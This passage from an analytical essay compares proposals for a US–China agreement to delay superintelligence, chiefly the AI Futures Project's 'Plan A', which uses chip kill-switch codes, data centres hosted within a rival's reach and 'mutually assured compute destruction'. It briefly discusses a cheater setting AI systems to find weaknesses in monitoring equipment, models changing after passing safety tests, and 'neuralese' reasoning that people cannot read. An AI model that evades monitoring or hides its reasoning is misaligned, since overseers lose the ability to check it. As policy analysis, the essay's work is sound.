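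Each government would also have to trust locks that its rival had helped to design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think existing commercial security chips would often be inadequate, because their makers expect weaker attackers and rush products to market. They suggest that the two sides design new ones together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could make its own security processor, and the AI chip would shut down if the two processors disagreed. Duplicating the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

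Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc build the processors that control the other's chips, because that bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict those chips. China would have particular reason to worry if it bought locked chips from American companies. It would also have to put locks in the chips it makes itself, and American inspectors would want to watch the installation.

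The third option is to place important data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner withdrew. This needs the least new technology, but construction would take one to four years, and both governments would have to find hosts they trusted. Plan A develops a version of this idea.

### Ending the halt

Supporters of Plan A object that the MIRI draft has no real way to end the halt. They argue that banning so much AI research would also slow the work needed to make superintelligence safe, and that governments could wait decades without getting much closer to a solution. They would instead keep developing AI slowly, under control, and use the stronger models to help with safety research.

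The draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might need a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), along with broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project. In the meantime, the technical body could permit larger runs for safety tests. Scher and colleagues think early AI systems used for safety research might be too weak to solve the hardest problems or might be untrustworthy.

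One sympathetic reader argued that a more detailed plan would be premature, and that the Council could approve new development once someone made a credible case that it was safe. This reasonably answers the complaint about detail, but the Council decides by consensus. If China thought a new system was safe and the United States did not, the halt would continue. China could then accept this or withdraw and lose its chips. A government that foresaw this might refuse to sign, even if it wanted a halt now.

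The halt might also end without anyone's approval. One Plan A author's personal guess is that an international pause would have a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, a halt would have less than a one in five chance of surviving for 20 years. Because the draft lets chip factories keep running, a collapse could release a large overhang of chips, unless the Council had capped production.

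## Plan A: computing power within the rival's reach

Plan A would let the world's stock of AI chips grow about ten-thousandfold during the 2030s, so its collapse could release an enormous overhang of computing power. To limit that danger, the plan would let the United States and China each destroy the other's new data centres at short notice if the deal failed, so neither would have to give up computing power in advance.

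The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published the plan in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Above all, the group wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster.

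### From licensed chips to audited sites

Washington and Beijing would begin with new chips, ordering the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers and sending inspectors to check. They would also locate the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives the authors' estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

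That figure looks optimistic for China. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If China held 8 per cent of them, the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 would make up about 4 per cent of its stock, assuming they still worked, and Beijing would have to help find them.

Owners would then move nearly all their chips to licensed sites that the other side could audit. Engineers would need one or two years to develop the monitoring equipment, which might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Companies would also have to publish their research, including their training methods and the activity logs of their research data centres, but not their customers' conversations. The two governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best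 human experts. They would use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A assumes that each side will hide what it can. In one branch of the scenario, China builds a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents beneath a hydroelectric power station. At the speed assumed earlier, these could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about two months. Plan A still predicts that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because the rest of the world would have 400 times as much computing power. An American project could be larger. If the United States held 80 per cent of the world's chips and hid 1.5 per cent of them, the hidden project would have 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

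Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears hidden projects more than this should also fear the present situation more. If a few hundred thousand chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could do it in months. He is right about that, but his argument supports having some agreement and does not show that this one would be safe.

80,000 Hours reports that he would now change the first step and have the United States regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it. One rule might require the companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which he guesses now take about half. He thinks this might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and would slow China too because Chinese companies copy so much American work. A later government could drop the rule overnight, so starting with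 it would be a small commitment.

### Continue messages and foreign sites

New chips would need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep working. If China stopped sending the codes, American chips would stop, and the United States would have the same power over Chinese chips. MIRI considered similar kill switches as a barrier to withdrawal, but in Plan A they are the main means of enforcement.

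Plan A also includes a cruder safeguard, in case an owner finds a way around the codes. The United States would build its new data centres within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their own chips before the other side arrived, so the chips would be lost with little bloodshed. If the data centres were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy them.

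The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo thinks they would gain jobs and influence over AI, and says the two powers could choose others if Canada or Mongolia refused. Electricity would be a problem too. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement put the capacity of Mongolia's entire grid at about 2 gigawatts, which would run roughly a million H100s. The AI Futures Project replied that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres. That is possible, but it would delay the first large sites.

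Each country would also keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach. Forethought reports that the United States would hold 80 per cent of the stored computing power, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent, in line with their shares before the deal. By 2040 the shares of computing power in use would be 35, 20 and 45 per cent. If both powers carried out their threats, the American advantage over China would return to ten to one, from less than two to one.

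The authors call their plan reversible because the storage is meant to restore the position from before the deal. But this also means that China would weaken itself relative to the United States by carrying out its threat, and an American president might find it easier to carry out such a threat than a Chinese president would. Larger Chinese reserves would make the two threats more equal, but the United States would then permanently give up part of its original lead.

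### How the overhang would grow

Forethought's main objection is that Plan A makes a breakdown more dangerous every year. In the scenario, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in all, and by about another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, so a hundredfold increase would speed it up about 25 times and a ten-thousandfold increase about 625 times.

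The first three columns after the date follow Forethought's calculation. The last column adds an invented assumption that 5 per cent of the year's work takes the same time however many chips are available.

| Deal breaks down in | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year | Length if 5 per cent of the work takes a fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
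| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 19 days |

The 2040 figure is very uncertain. The speed-up would be about 240 at the low end of the scenario's range for growth after 2033, and about 1,600 at the high end. A commenter on the Forethought essay also objected that some steps cannot go faster. More chips will not shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. As the last column shows, even a few such steps would make the second hundredfold increase matter much less than the first. Governments would still have only weeks to respond instead of a year.

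The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies could keep inventing better algorithms, but the participating governments, which the scenario calls the Consortium, would forbid the use of any they judged too dangerous. Companies would have to publish all their algorithms, so a cheater could adopt every forbidden one at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, so more of them would have to keep the deal.

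How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If unrestricted development would almost certainly kill everyone, a failed deal that speeds it up does little additional harm. But without a deal, a shortage of chips might prevent an intelligence explosion, and in that case Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid. Forethought accepts the plan's basic logic but is unsure which of these cases is true.

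### Detecting a violation

The time available to detect cheating would shrink as the stock of chips grew. By the simple calculation, if the other side needed three days to notice and stop a violation, a cheater in 2033 would have completed about a fifth of its intelligence explosion by then, but one in 2040 would have finished on the first day. A cheater that had copied its models elsewhere would also lead the race to rebuild.

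Kokotajlo proposes publishing the research logs as they are produced. Monthly inspections would give a company four weeks to cheat between visits, and a skilled team might pass off dangerous work as harmless. If the logs were public, rival companies and foreign governments would search them constantly and have good reason to report anything suspicious.

This would probably work well against a company that broke the rules openly. It offers less protection against a state that tampers with the monitoring equipment, since the logs would then look normal. Forethought worries that a cheater could set millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the equipment, and proposes that all AI systems refuse such work. A reader of the announcement pointed to a footnote in the plan conceding that a cheater might hide research inside data that looks innocent.

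*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of *AI 2040*, stresses that even a complete log might not settle whether a training run was dangerous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts might look at the same training run and disagree about the danger. Deterrence works less well when nobody is sure what will trigger it.

### Destroying the data centres

Withholding the codes could stop a cheater within hours. If the cheater had already disabled the mechanism, its rival would have to use force, and the cheater might already have sent troops to defend its sites or prepared to disrupt the attack. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. The host would also have to let the rival's forces in or carry out the attack itself.

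The scheme becomes harder to run as other countries catch up. If Europe had its own advanced AI industry, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European project, and could not stop one that China and Europe ran together. This is a serious weakness because the plan expects countries other than the United States and China to hold 45 per cent of the computing power in use by 2040.

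Destroying data centres might also not be enough, because by the late 2030s robots could quickly build new chip factories to supply new data centres. The plan therefore confines robots and chip factories to special economic zones where a rival could destroy them too. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would wreck most of the physical economy.

### Willingness to carry out the threat

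The scheme is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, under which Washington does not attack Moscow because Moscow would retaliate. Applied to data centres, the same reasoning would lead China not to destroy American data centres, because the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return. Forethought points out that this protects a country that cheats. Plan A depends on a government being willing to attack the cheater's data centres, which is what this kind of deterrence is supposed to prevent.

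Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says it should be. If destruction cost little, governments would threaten it over tariffs. He wants them to threaten it only over something they fear even more than the destruction, and to use ordinary diplomacy for everything else. But he also describes a scenario in which the threat fails. A new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are doubtful but not terrified, so they let the companies go ahead and hope it turns out well. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have gained several years and would know much more about the risk.

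His answer is reasonable for a clear attempt at world domination, but much less reassuring for ambiguous cases, which seem more likely. Suppose a government would lose a tenth as much by destroying the data centres as it would in a catastrophe, and that destroying them would certainly prevent the catastrophe. It should destroy them if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. If the economy later depends so heavily on AI that the government would lose half as much by destroying them as it would in the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The threat therefore becomes less credible over the same years in which the overhang becomes more dangerous.

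The scenario's economy makes this worse, because by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs and most live on a citizens' dividend whose value is tied to computing power. A president who provoked the destruction of American data centres would cut off the income of nearly every voter.

One remedy Forethought offers is to program very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm would be a disaster. Even a 1 per cent chance of one each year adds up to almost 10 per cent over a decade. The programmers would also need an exact definition of a violation, which the plan lacks.

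### Disputes short of destruction

In the scenario, the United States and China quarrel in 2031 over continual learning, a technique that would let AI systems learn new skills while they work. A Chinese company makes a breakthrough. Chinese regulators think the technique is safe, but American regulators fear it would make safety tests worthless, since a model could change after passing them. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after threats and bargaining they agree that both countries will ban the technique.

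*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. Agreements normally narrow what the parties have to bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. Plan A would leave the two governments to threaten each other case by case, with each able to cripple the other's economy, and its critic asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A procedure would also be hard to add, because with only two members nobody could break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

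One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the status quo even without a better design. The critic answered that governments might never sign such a deal, because they would be exchanging a vague risk from AI for a definite risk that their main rival could ruin them, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. China might trigger the destruction because its economy depended less on chips, or it might fear that an unstable American president would trigger it.

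The critic's argument is stronger. Under the Iran deal, a complaint had to go through several stages before sanctions returned, and small breaches still had no suitable penalty. Plan A's codes could provide one if the chips could restart after an interruption. A government could then withhold messages from 5 per cent of the chips for a week, and from more if the violation continued. The penalty would be small enough to use and easy to undo, and the other side could retaliate in the same way without either side losing its data centres.

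### Who would want the deal

Plan A predicts that China will agree because it is behind and would therefore benefit from an enforced tie. A critic doubts that Beijing sees itself as behind. He puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, among other things. One author replied, conceding that this would weaken China's reasons for signing, but thought it would strengthen America's.

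Forethought worries, conversely, that the deal would help China too much. China's share of the computing power in use would rise from 8 to 20 per cent while the American share fell from 80 to 35, and every company would have to publish its algorithms. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be in a much stronger position than today. Destroying them would remove China's extra chips but not what it had learned. Washington could therefore take back only part of its concession, and doing so would also destroy its own data centres.

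### Hardware first or software first

Forethought would have the two kinds of progress resume in the opposite order. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, companies would need years to build the extra hardware.

It concedes two large drawbacks. More chips allow companies to run big models that reason in ordinary words, which people can check. Progress through software may instead favour smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people cannot read. Better software also leaks, and a secret project can use it at once. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years 500,000 hidden chips could do what about 120 million could have done at the start. If efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year, those chips would match only about 1.9 million. Forethought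 suggests tightening security and developing algorithms that work well only on very large systems or on hardware that a secret project would not have.

It still leans towards software first because that order keeps more options open. Governments can add chips later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route. But if they build the chips first and then find that nobody can detect cheating fast enough, they will have to persuade owners to destroy enormously valuable property.

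Kokotajlo thinks software is the harder of the two to reverse, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New designs are also more likely than larger versions of old ones to break existing safety methods. Spare chips also make it easier to use safer models that need more computing power. If such a model needs ten times as much, a country whose chip stock is growing tenfold every year or two will soon have enough, while one with a fixed stock would have to work ten times more slowly. Even so, he calls Forethought's version "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it.

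Plan A and Forethought are both right about what is hard to reverse. Chips wear out within several years and can be shredded, but their owners will resist losing them. Once an algorithm is published, its owners cannot stop it from spreading and inspectors cannot destroy it. Forethought's order seems safer if governments can keep software progress slow, because they could then add hardware in agreed amounts as monitoring improved. If they cannot, hidden chips would become more dangerous even under a ban on new ones. Plan A does not easily solve the problem of fast software progress either, because it also relies on regulators to hold back published methods.

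Another reader of the AI Futures Project announcement proposed going much further by destroying many existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the engineers. He estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate again if the deal failed. One of the announcement's authors called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might matter a great deal in a world without data centres, even though it would matter little in a world full of them. The reader replied that hidden chips would break down within about five years, and that a secret AI would have few robots or factories to take over.

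### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would face sabotage by its rivals, who might secretly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. The three argued that the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Hendrycks complained that Plan A had used the idea without credit, and its authors promised to add a footnote.

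Sabotage avoids part of Forethought's objection, because a government can corrupt a rival's training run without automatically losing its own data centres. It can also start small. But small acts of sabotage are easy to undo, since engineers can restore a saved copy of the model once they find the fault. Secret sabotage may not deter at all if the victim mistakes it for ordinary failures. Open attacks on the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that Plan A's foreign sites are meant to avoid.

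Two governments that signed Plan A would still depend on such threats at first, because the chip locks and the foreign data centres would take years to prepare. Until then, each side's existing chips would be on its own soil and run without the other's permission.
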